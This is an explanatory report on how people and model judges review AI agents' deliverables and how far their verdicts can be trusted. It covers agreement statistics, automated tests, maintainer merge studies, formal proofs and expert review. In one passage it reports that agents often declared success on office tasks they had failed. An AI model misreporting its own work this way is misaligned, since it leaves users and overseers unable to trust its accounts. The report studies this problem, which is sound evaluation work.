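# Reviewing the work of AI agents: how people and models judge its value, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

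## What reviewing agent work involves and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet program or a code editor, and takes many steps on its own to carry out a task. People now give agents whole assignments and get back finished files, usually called deliverables, such as a report, a workbook, a set of drawings or a change to a program. Someone then has to decide whether to use the deliverable. The methods for deciding come from software testing, the everyday practice of editors and senior colleagues, and statistics that researchers in medicine and psychology developed to compare human raters.

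Suppose a maker of refrigerated vans is thinking of opening a sales office in Poland and asks an agent for a market report, listing the sections to include. The agent returns thirty pages with every section in place, labelled charts and a source under each table. But the report estimates what haulage firms earn from carrying chilled goods, and the van maker needed to know how many vans those firms are likely to buy. Even if every figure is correct, the report doesn't help the van maker decide whether to open the office.

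This report is well formed, meaning that it is complete, readable and in the requested format. But it has no value in context, because the person who asked for it cannot use it as they intended. A program can check most of the form by opening the file and counting headings. Checking the value takes semantic review, which means judging a deliverable by what it says and how well it serves its purpose. To do that here, the reviewer has to know about the sales office.

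Form still matters, because a workbook that will not open is useless whatever it contains. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out delegated digital work, describes a benchmark of office tasks in which each file must open and be editable before its content earns any score. Useful work that is poorly formatted is also fairly common. A three-line email with the right number of vans would have served the client well but failed every item on a formatting checklist.

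Readers used to treat polish as weak evidence of effort, since polish took time. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that this no longer works in academic writing, because agents produce fluent, professionally formatted text by default. A hasty study with thin results now looks much like a careful one, so peer reviewers have to work harder to tell them apart. Researchers from Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the term "workslop" for this problem in offices, writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Fortune (2025) gives their definition as AI-generated content that passes for good work but lacks the substance to advance the task. Reviewers therefore can't identify workslop by its formatting and have to judge whether it helps with the task.

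When a sender doesn't check AI-generated work, the recipient may have to review it unexpectedly. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described recipients having to verify claims, cut the excess or redo the job because the sender had skipped the checking. One respondent objected to polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". These are complaints about colleagues, so they do not show how often the drafts were wrong.

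### Who reviews, what they see and what they hand back

The client knows the purpose of the work best, but may lack the skill to check the figures and often lacks the time. A peer who does the same job can check them and may also know the client's situation. A hired expert usually learns the purpose from a written brief, and so can't consider anything the brief leaves out. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) sometimes use experts to stand in for the client. One example is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents complete freelance projects. Xu and colleagues report that its trained evaluators and subject experts judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's work completes the project at least as well as a human's did.

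A model judge is a language model that grades the work. Some model judges, called agent judges, also open files, run code and use software while they grade. Xu and colleagues cite BankerToolBench, a benchmark of investment banking tasks, whose judge has the same tools as the agent being tested, so it can run code to check the formulas in a spreadsheet. They add that the extra steps introduce new failures, such as missed checks and unstable judgements.

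Reviewers also differ in what they see. They may have only the deliverable, the source files behind it too, or a record of the agent's steps as well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested how much the record helps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs of office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Every run contained an error. Participants reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions when they had the chat window and the output, and in 15 of 23 when they also had a diagram of the agent's steps.

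The diagram helped most when the mistake was in the structure of the work. In one task, the agent's instructions swapped two groups of articles, sending relevant ones to a spreadsheet and irrelevant ones to the team's message channel. One reviewer in six caught this from the chat and output, and five in six caught it with the diagram. In the CV task, the agent accepted an invented place name as a location in Europe. The diagram made little difference there (two of six against three of six), because finding the error meant questioning one line of a CV.

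The swapped articles are also a small example of value in context. The agent followed the written request, but the request did not match what the user needed. A reviewer who compared the output only with the request would have found nothing wrong.

Participants who looked only at the output were right in one of ten sessions. In interviews, Wu and colleagues found that these reviewers tended to check whether the expected files and entries were there, but not whether the contents were correct. Participants who compared one source against another, such as the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose their own way of checking, so differences between the people may explain some of that gap. Every run contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often the diagram leads people to reject good work.

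Agents can produce a lot of material for a reviewer to read. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on agents' research reports and coding records. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the coding records 49,400. A reviewer checking whether an agent used its tools properly may have to look at every tool call in such a record.

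Leaving out the record can also hide mistakes. Xu and colleagues point to a benchmark in which agents query a company's customer database and are scored only on their answers. A correct answer there does not establish that the queries were correct. Other benchmarks inspect the database afterwards, which also reveals changes that nobody asked for.

Verdicts also take different forms. In whole-work review, the reviewer gives one overall judgement, often simply accept or reject. With a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, the reviewer marks each criterion as met or unmet, or scores it. The method of combining the marks can decide the result. If the van report meets 19 of 20 criteria, it scores 95% under partial credit but fails under all-pass grading, which requires a deliverable to meet every criterion. Failing the report is reasonable if the unmet criterion is "estimates how many vans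 buyers will purchase", but not if it is "numbers the pages".

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two deliverables for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations, has experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and reports how often they rate the model's work as better or as good. The results of many comparisons can be used to compute Elo scores, where a larger gap between two competitors means the higher-rated one is more likely to win. People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to put a number on either. But the result depends on what a report is compared with, so a report can beat a worse one and still be of no use to the client.

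People disagree about which way of reviewing agents' work deserves trust. Some would rely as much as possible on checks that need no judgement, such as running a program's tests or comparing a database with its correct final state. Others would have someone who knows the job give a single verdict on the entire deliverable. A third group wants experts to list beforehand what good work must contain, so that reviewers look for the same things. A fourth would let models do the reviewing, because agents already produce more than people can read. The disagreement is largely about facts: how much qualified people agree with one another, whether model judges stay accurate as the work improves, whether work can win approval without being better, and which decisions a fallible review can still support.

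### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of verdicts on the same work. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) defines it as the extent to which measurements can be replicated. The paper distinguishes interrater reliability, which compares two or more raters on the same subjects, from intrarater reliability, which compares one rater's repeated measurements. Validity is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure, which for agent work is usually value in context.

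Two reviewers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If each is given the van report and the list of requested sections, each will tick off the sections and accept it. One participant in Wu and colleagues' experiment judged the CV task in the same way. The folder held three CVs and the finished sheet had three entries, one of which read "fit", "so I assumed it worked". A second reviewer with the same habit would have agreed without adding any information.

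*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is consistent but measures nothing. Under the paper's two-part test, a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. In the experiment, the quality was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's wording or layout. Others made it broader ("in this basin" became "in all basins") or more certain ("may improve" became "substantially and consistently improves"). Human annotators established which way each edit moved the claim.

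Across seven model judges, at settings that kept all of them highly stable, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim broader than when it made a claim more certain. The edits were deliberately small, sometimes a couple of words, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a judge would miss a report on the wrong subject. They do show that a judge can be highly stable and still have poor sensitivity. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither rate limits the other. They recommend reporting both, because an equally weighted average gives the same score to a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit.

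Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges and three human annotators scored legal analyses for comprehensiveness. The models agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09 (higher values mean closer agreement). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The models shared a standard that differed from the annotators'. It is harder to tell whether that standard was worse, because the annotators agreed so little that any judge's scores would correlate weakly with their average.

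A judge still needs some reliability, because one that gives opposite verdicts on the same report cannot be right both times. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test reliability first. They insert typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into a judge's instructions, and compare the judge with human raters only if its measurements stay stable.

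### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict, is simple to compute but easily misread. In a hypothetical case, two reviewers each accept or reject the same 100 deliverables.

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

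They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them rejects 94% of everything, and two people who rejected 94% at random, without opening a file, would also agree most of the time. They would both reject 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the deliverables and both accept 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, for a chance agreement of 88.7% (adding before rounding). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers fill:

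kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

If the reviewers still disagree on eight deliverables but agree on accepting 46 and rejecting 46, raw agreement is still 92%. Chance agreement drops to 50%, however, and kappa rises to 0.84. This is called the base-rate effect, where the base rate is the share of deliverables that are actually acceptable. When nearly all the work is bad or nearly all is good, kappa can be low even though the reviewers rarely disagree.

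*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), 52 as "fit" and one as "unfit", but kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the agreements to 27 "fit" and 26 "unfit" and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

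The kappa of 0.18 can be read as a defect of the statistic or as a warning about the examiners, and both readings have some merit. Kappa values from studies with different base rates are not comparable, and a low one does not show that the raters were careless. But the dog examiners gave little sign that they could recognise the same unfit eye, as separate agreement rates for each verdict show. For "unfit", the rate is twice the number of joint "unfit" verdicts, divided by that same number plus the number of disagreements, which gives 2 / (2 + 7), or 22%. For "fit", it is 94%. The invented reviewers have the same trouble with acceptable work, with agreement rates of 33% for acceptances and 96% for rejections. If the purpose of the review is to find the few usable deliverables, the 33% rate is the main concern.

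An adjusted kappa ignores the base rate and equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.77 for the dogs and 0.84 for the invented reviewers. Kowalska and colleagues advise reporting it alongside the ordinary kappa, not instead of it. They also regard the common verbal labels for kappa as somewhat arbitrary. Their own kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

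Raw percentage agreement on agent work should therefore be reported with the mix of verdicts. The two groups of people who labelled Peng and colleagues' data agreed on 90.4% of criteria, slightly less than the invented reviewers, but their kappa was 0.808 because their verdicts split about evenly between met and unmet. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of agents on long professional projects, reports that an expert and a model judge gave the same verdict on 93.31% of 478 rubric decisions. The kappa for those decisions could be high or low, depending on how many criteria the work met.

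### Scores on a scale

For scores on a scale, such as marks out of ten, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the deliverables. It is the true variance divided by the sum of true and error variance. If one reviewer always marks a point lower than the other, this lowers the "absolute agreement" form of the correlation but not the "consistency" form. Koo and Li suggest reading values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, but note that no standard threshold exists.

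A form of the base-rate problem also affects this coefficient. If all the deliverables are about equally good, there is little true variance, and the coefficient is low however careful the reviewers are. Koo and Li therefore advise using at least 30 varied samples and three raters.

A related statistic, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, measures whether the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers consistently. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that it can mislead about a judge's reliability. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. A model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marked the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. The coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore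 have scored about the same, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability. In simulations that kept the error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu makes the same objection to Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. They vary the wording of the instructions, which does reveal something about the judge itself. But their reliability figure is also a ratio that depends on how much the samples vary, so a model could fall below 0.7 because the samples were of uniform quality.

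### False passes and false fails

Agreement statistics make no distinction between the two reviewers. When correct verdicts are available, one can also measure how often a reviewer is wrong and in which direction. A false pass is bad work accepted, and a false fail is good work rejected. In Zhu's experiment, the judge marked 10.4% of the points missing from answers as present, and 0.1% of the points present as missing. Nearly all of its errors on single items were therefore false passes, which can't be seen from the 4.72% error rate or the 0.52. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so whoever maintains the checklist can start by rewriting those five.

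Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the base rate much as raw agreement does. If 6 of 100 deliverables are acceptable, a reviewer who rejects everything unread is 94% accurate. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on good work and the accuracy on bad work:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good work accepted + share of bad work rejected)

The reviewer who rejects everything gets 0% of the good work right and 100% of the bad, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Zhu's judge gets 99.9% right on checklist points that are present in the answers and 89.6% on those that are absent, for a balanced accuracy of about 94.8%. If only a tenth of the points had been present and the two error rates had stayed the same, its overall error would have risen from under 5% to about 9.4%, but its balanced accuracy would not have changed.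 Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy for this reason. They compute it separately for each type of criterion and then average the results, so that a judge cannot score well just by being good at the most common type.

The calculation needs a correct verdict for every item. Zhu's data was constructed so that each item had one. Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that called for subjective preference or lacked a fixed reference. They then had two groups label everything independently and rechecked each disagreement against the evidence. The labeling and rechecking took about 500 hours of skilled work. Whether a market report helps someone decide about a sales office is similar to the questions they removed, and the closest thing to a correct answer to such a question is usually another reviewer's opinion.

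## The case for checks that need no judgement

People can avoid depending on a reviewer's opinion by asking agents only for results that a program can check. For example, after an agent fixes a bug that a customer reported, a program can run the code to test whether the bug is gone. Supporters of this approach would grade agents by running tests like that one, by inspecting a company's databases and inboxes after the agent has finished, or by requiring a formal proof that a computer verifies step by step.

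Once someone has written a check, nobody's taste affects the verdict. A well-built check gives the same verdict on the same work every time, so two teams testing the same agent can compare their results. It is also quick enough to run on every attempt, whereas an expert might have time to review only a sample.

A program can also ignore what the agent says about its own work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found that agents often declared success after failing at office tasks. Anthropic's Opus did so in 72% of its failures, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. Shepard and Salimans also avoid model judges, because one model's score would then depend on another model's opinion.

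### Running the original authors' tests

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The pull request also included tests.

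According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's fix, but doesn't see the tests. After the agent edits the code, a program runs two groups of tests on it. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's fix and passed afterwards, so they show whether the agent has solved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent's change, or patch, has to pass every test in both groups.

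Grading a patch this way takes no judgement, but people had to use judgement to write the tests. Some tests in the original SWE-bench checked for details that no agent could have known. In one task, the issue described a setting that had no effect. To pass the test, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion hidden from the agent. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and removed 68.3% of the tasks.

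Problems remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

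These are false fails, and a program repeats them as consistently as its correct verdicts. OpenAI chose tasks that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. The audit also found that leading models could recite some of the original fixes from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

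### Inspecting the final state

AutomationBench applies the same idea to office work. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built it around simulated versions of 47 such applications, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The agent receives one instruction and works alone. A program then checks only the records, messages and files the agent has left behind, not its reply or the steps it took.

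Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* works through an example. A salesperson asks the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and to notify the right team. The database holds three customers with similar names. A spreadsheet lists an old exchange rate and a newer one, and the rules about whom to notify are in an email that the agent has to find. The program checks six things:

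- the agent marked the correct deal as won
- it sent the executive team an email giving the deal, the amount of $156,000 and the customer's tier
- it sent the same details to the support team, because the customer's parent company has an urgent complaint open
- it sent no notice to any of three other addresses, each of which would be a plausible mistake (one check per address).

Without the last three checks, an agent could pass by emailing everybody.

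Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version on 657 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the checks into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it meets. The Meridian task has three objectives and three guardrails. If an agent updates the deal and emails the executives but forgets the support team, it would score 67% under Artificial Analysis' method but zero under Zapier's official score, which uses all-pass grading.

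The best model passed 9.9% of the tasks when Shepard and Salimans published their paper in April 2026. By December, the highest scores on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

Zapier calls AutomationBench "a benchmark for outcomes, not output", which is fair for tasks meant to change a record or send a notice. But Shepard and Salimans include only such tasks. Every task must change something concrete, and its success criteria can't be free-form. When a task calls for a decision, such as how promising a sales lead is, the agent has to record its answer in a field so that the program can compare it with the expected answer.

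The program can therefore confirm that an email contains "$156,000", but it can't check whether the executives would understand the email. It could confirm that the van maker's market report was in the right folder. It could check the report's estimate of the number of vans only if somebody had already worked out the answer, and then the van maker would have little need for the report.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

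Code is a harder case for this view, because programs can check so much of it. If tests covered most of what matters about a patch, a project's maintainers would merge most of the patches that pass. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two studies of whether maintainers would merge them.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each one. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every task, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, looking for five kinds of failure. A change counted as mergeable only if it had none.

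| Failure | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 changes could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed every test. Apart from problems with the core function, the changes that passed had about as many problems as those that failed.

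Four changes are a very small sample. Even if maintainers could merge half of all passing changes as they stood, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. METR also notes that both projects have unusually strict standards and that its agent was a basic one. The passing changes still had some value. The staff estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

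The second study, from March 2026, was larger and used the people who make these decisions. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, along with 47 patches that human developers had written for the same set of issues and that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

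The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or 32 of the 47, even though their own projects had once merged all of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' scores in three steps:

1. It took 68% as the score that good work gets from these reviewers, and counted it as 100%.
2. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 34 / 68 = 50%.
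3. It compared the result with the model's score on the automated tests, which needed no adjustment because every human patch passes them.

A patch that failed the tests counted as a rejection, and maintainers generally didn't review it. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers after the adjustment, and 34.9 points higher without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

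The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty this creates. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, so there is little doubt that it exists.

The 68% is also evidence for automated tests. These maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had approved, whereas the tests passed all of them. The disagreement seems to be mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing any patch that the maintainers judged to be more than 80% of the way there, but the models' scores were still about half their scores on the automated tests.

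Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers have to work with that code afterwards, though a supporter of tests could call these objections a matter of taste. But maintainers also found errors that the tests missed, rejecting patches that passed every test but broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus improved on its predecessor mostly by passing tests that the earlier model had failed, but with code that maintainers still rejected for its quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

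The study doesn't establish whether the gap is growing, and METR calls the evidence weak. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on tests, but with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the best models of their time are included, and it reverses for scikit-learn alone.

METR also qualifies the main result. The models had one attempt at each patch, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

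The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote down their requirements for merging a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. FrontierCode combines tests with written criteria, and maintainers don't read the individual patches, so its scores can't show whether the gap that METR measured has narrowed.

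### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can verify every step. A proof that Lean accepts covers every case of the statement, whereas a test tries only a few inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses Lean for a benchmark of unsolved problems. Each conjecture is written in Lean, and the model must prove either it or its negation.

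Ordinary written proofs take much more work to check than proofs in Lean. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind reviewed 200 AI-written candidate solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and judged only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". Lean would have rejected every faulty argument in such a batch with very little work.

Proof-checking software will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, explains that the software checks a proof against the statement as someone has encoded it, and can't confirm that the encoding captures what the mathematician meant. The software also can't determine whether the result is new.

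This happened with Erdős problem 124 in late 2025. Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, produced a proof that Lean accepted. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked on 30 November whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it proved a weaker version of the problem, and the original was still open. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* describes the weaker version as significantly easier than the problem Erdős intended.

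A person still has to judge the statement, though a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes one way to do this. Aristotle found formal solutions to eight problems from the notebook, a long-running collection of open questions in group theory. It also wrote the formal statements, most of which needed little editing. The team then translated the solutions back into ordinary mathematics and shared them with the notebook's editors and the people who had posed the problems. Like a client, the people who posed the problems know what they wanted to find out.

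### What people do with the work afterwards

Another way to avoid asking for an opinion is to see what people do with the work. Public software projects record which pull requests their maintainers merge and what later happens to the code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% and left the rest open. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

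These rates are much higher than METR's, perhaps partly because agents in real projects can revise their work. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 of the pull requests closely. In 32 of them, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent acted on it. Maintainers merged 30 of those 32.

But many merges involve little visible review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and in 79.1% of them found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merges 34.5% of its agent pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5% of its human pull requests. When a person does review an agent's work, the only human reviewer is most often the person who set the agent the task.

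Other reviewers are agents. Among the agent pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that received any review, 57.63% had comments only from other agents. Merges can also be quick. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that agent changes meant to make software run faster took a median of 0.03 hours (about two minutes) to merge, compared with 2.65 hours for human changes. Some of the people who merged them may have checked the code before opening the pull request, which would leave no record, but a merge after two minutes is still weaker evidence of value than a merge after a careful reading.

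A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. Only the failures are good evidence about the code, because a duplicate may be excellent work that somebody else finished first.

Checking whether merged changes are later undone might correct for careless merging. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how often projects reverted, or undid, a merged change within 90 days. They reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, while the rates for three other agents did not differ detectably from the human rate. But Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages attached to later changes, so the count misses code that somebody rewrote without calling it a revert. People also choose which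 agent to use for which job, so Codex may have had easier ones.

Studies of how long agents' code lasts have conflicting results. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 650,000 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. At any given time after merging, agents' lines were 17% less likely to be changed than human lines in the same project. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found the opposite for whole functions and classes. Projects later removed 7.33% of those added by agents, typically after 3 days, and 4.10% of those added by humans, typically after 34 days.

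Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agent and human code changed at similar overall rates across 182 projects, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. Each extra 10 percentage points in the share of a project's changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of its agent code, although the study can't show that the missing reviews were the cause.

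Part of the conflict comes from whether researchers count lines or pull requests. Suppose a project has merged 100 pull requests, one with 10,000 lines and 99 with ten lines each, and someone later reformats the large one. That changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. Rahman and colleagues got their 17% by weighting every pull request equally, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when every line is weighted equally.

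In the follow-up *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same projects in 88 ways and applied the methods of five published studies to their own data. Each of the five results changed when they altered a single choice. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes, for example, depended on the rule for classifying a change as a fix. But code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code under nearly every method.

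Even a perfect count of surviving lines would be hard to interpret. Programmers change code to extend it as well as to repair it, so a useful function may attract many edits, while one that nobody uses can stay untouched for years. Payment would be a more direct sign that a client found the work useful, but these studies of open-source projects don't record it. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators stand in for the paying client. Outcomes take months to appear, so they can show whether past reviewers judged well. They come too late for someone who must accept or reject a deliverable today.

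## The case for whole-work review by people who know the job

Someone who has to decide today whether an agent's finished work is good enough can show it to a person who does that kind of job and ask. Supporters of this approach argue that the work's value depends on its purpose and on professional standards that nobody can list in full beforehand. An experienced designer, for example, may immediately spot a fault that they never thought to write a rule against.

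One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, along with photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the ring by Anthropic's Fable 5 as much better than earlier AI attempts. On closer inspection, it was still unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. A checklist based on the client's request would cover the stone, the 3D model and the images, but probably not the shape of the prongs.

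The ring is one of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built with the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that experts need to judge each project as a whole, for example to decide whether an architectural plan is correct, and that automated systems can't reliably do this.

### How the Remote Labor Index reviews a project

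*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, including animations, building plans, games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5.

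An agent receives the brief and the input files. A reviewer then reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable to see what finished work looks like, and compares the agent's files with it. A web-based viewer displays dozens of file formats, including 3D models and architectural drawings. The reviewer gives the agent's work one of three scores, with a written reason:

- **1:** the work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or its quality is significantly lower, so a reasonable client would not accept it
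- **2:** the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it
- **3:** the work meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

The final verdict is the majority vote of three independent reviews. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work scores 2 or 3.

Mazeika and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the work, regardless of the reviewers' own taste. Reviewers also allow a "zone of acceptable error", which means they must forgive small flaws or missing minor parts in the agent's work if the professional's deliverable has similar ones. Their training covers common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical text in images. They fail a deliverable as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable.

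Reviewers also compare agents with one another. They look at two agents' deliverables alongside the professional's and judge which agent's work is closer to something a reasonable client would accept, and which is of higher quality. The agent whose work is closer to acceptable wins, unless both agents have completed the project, in which case the one with the higher-quality work wins. Elo scores from these comparisons can show progress even among agents that fail nearly every project.

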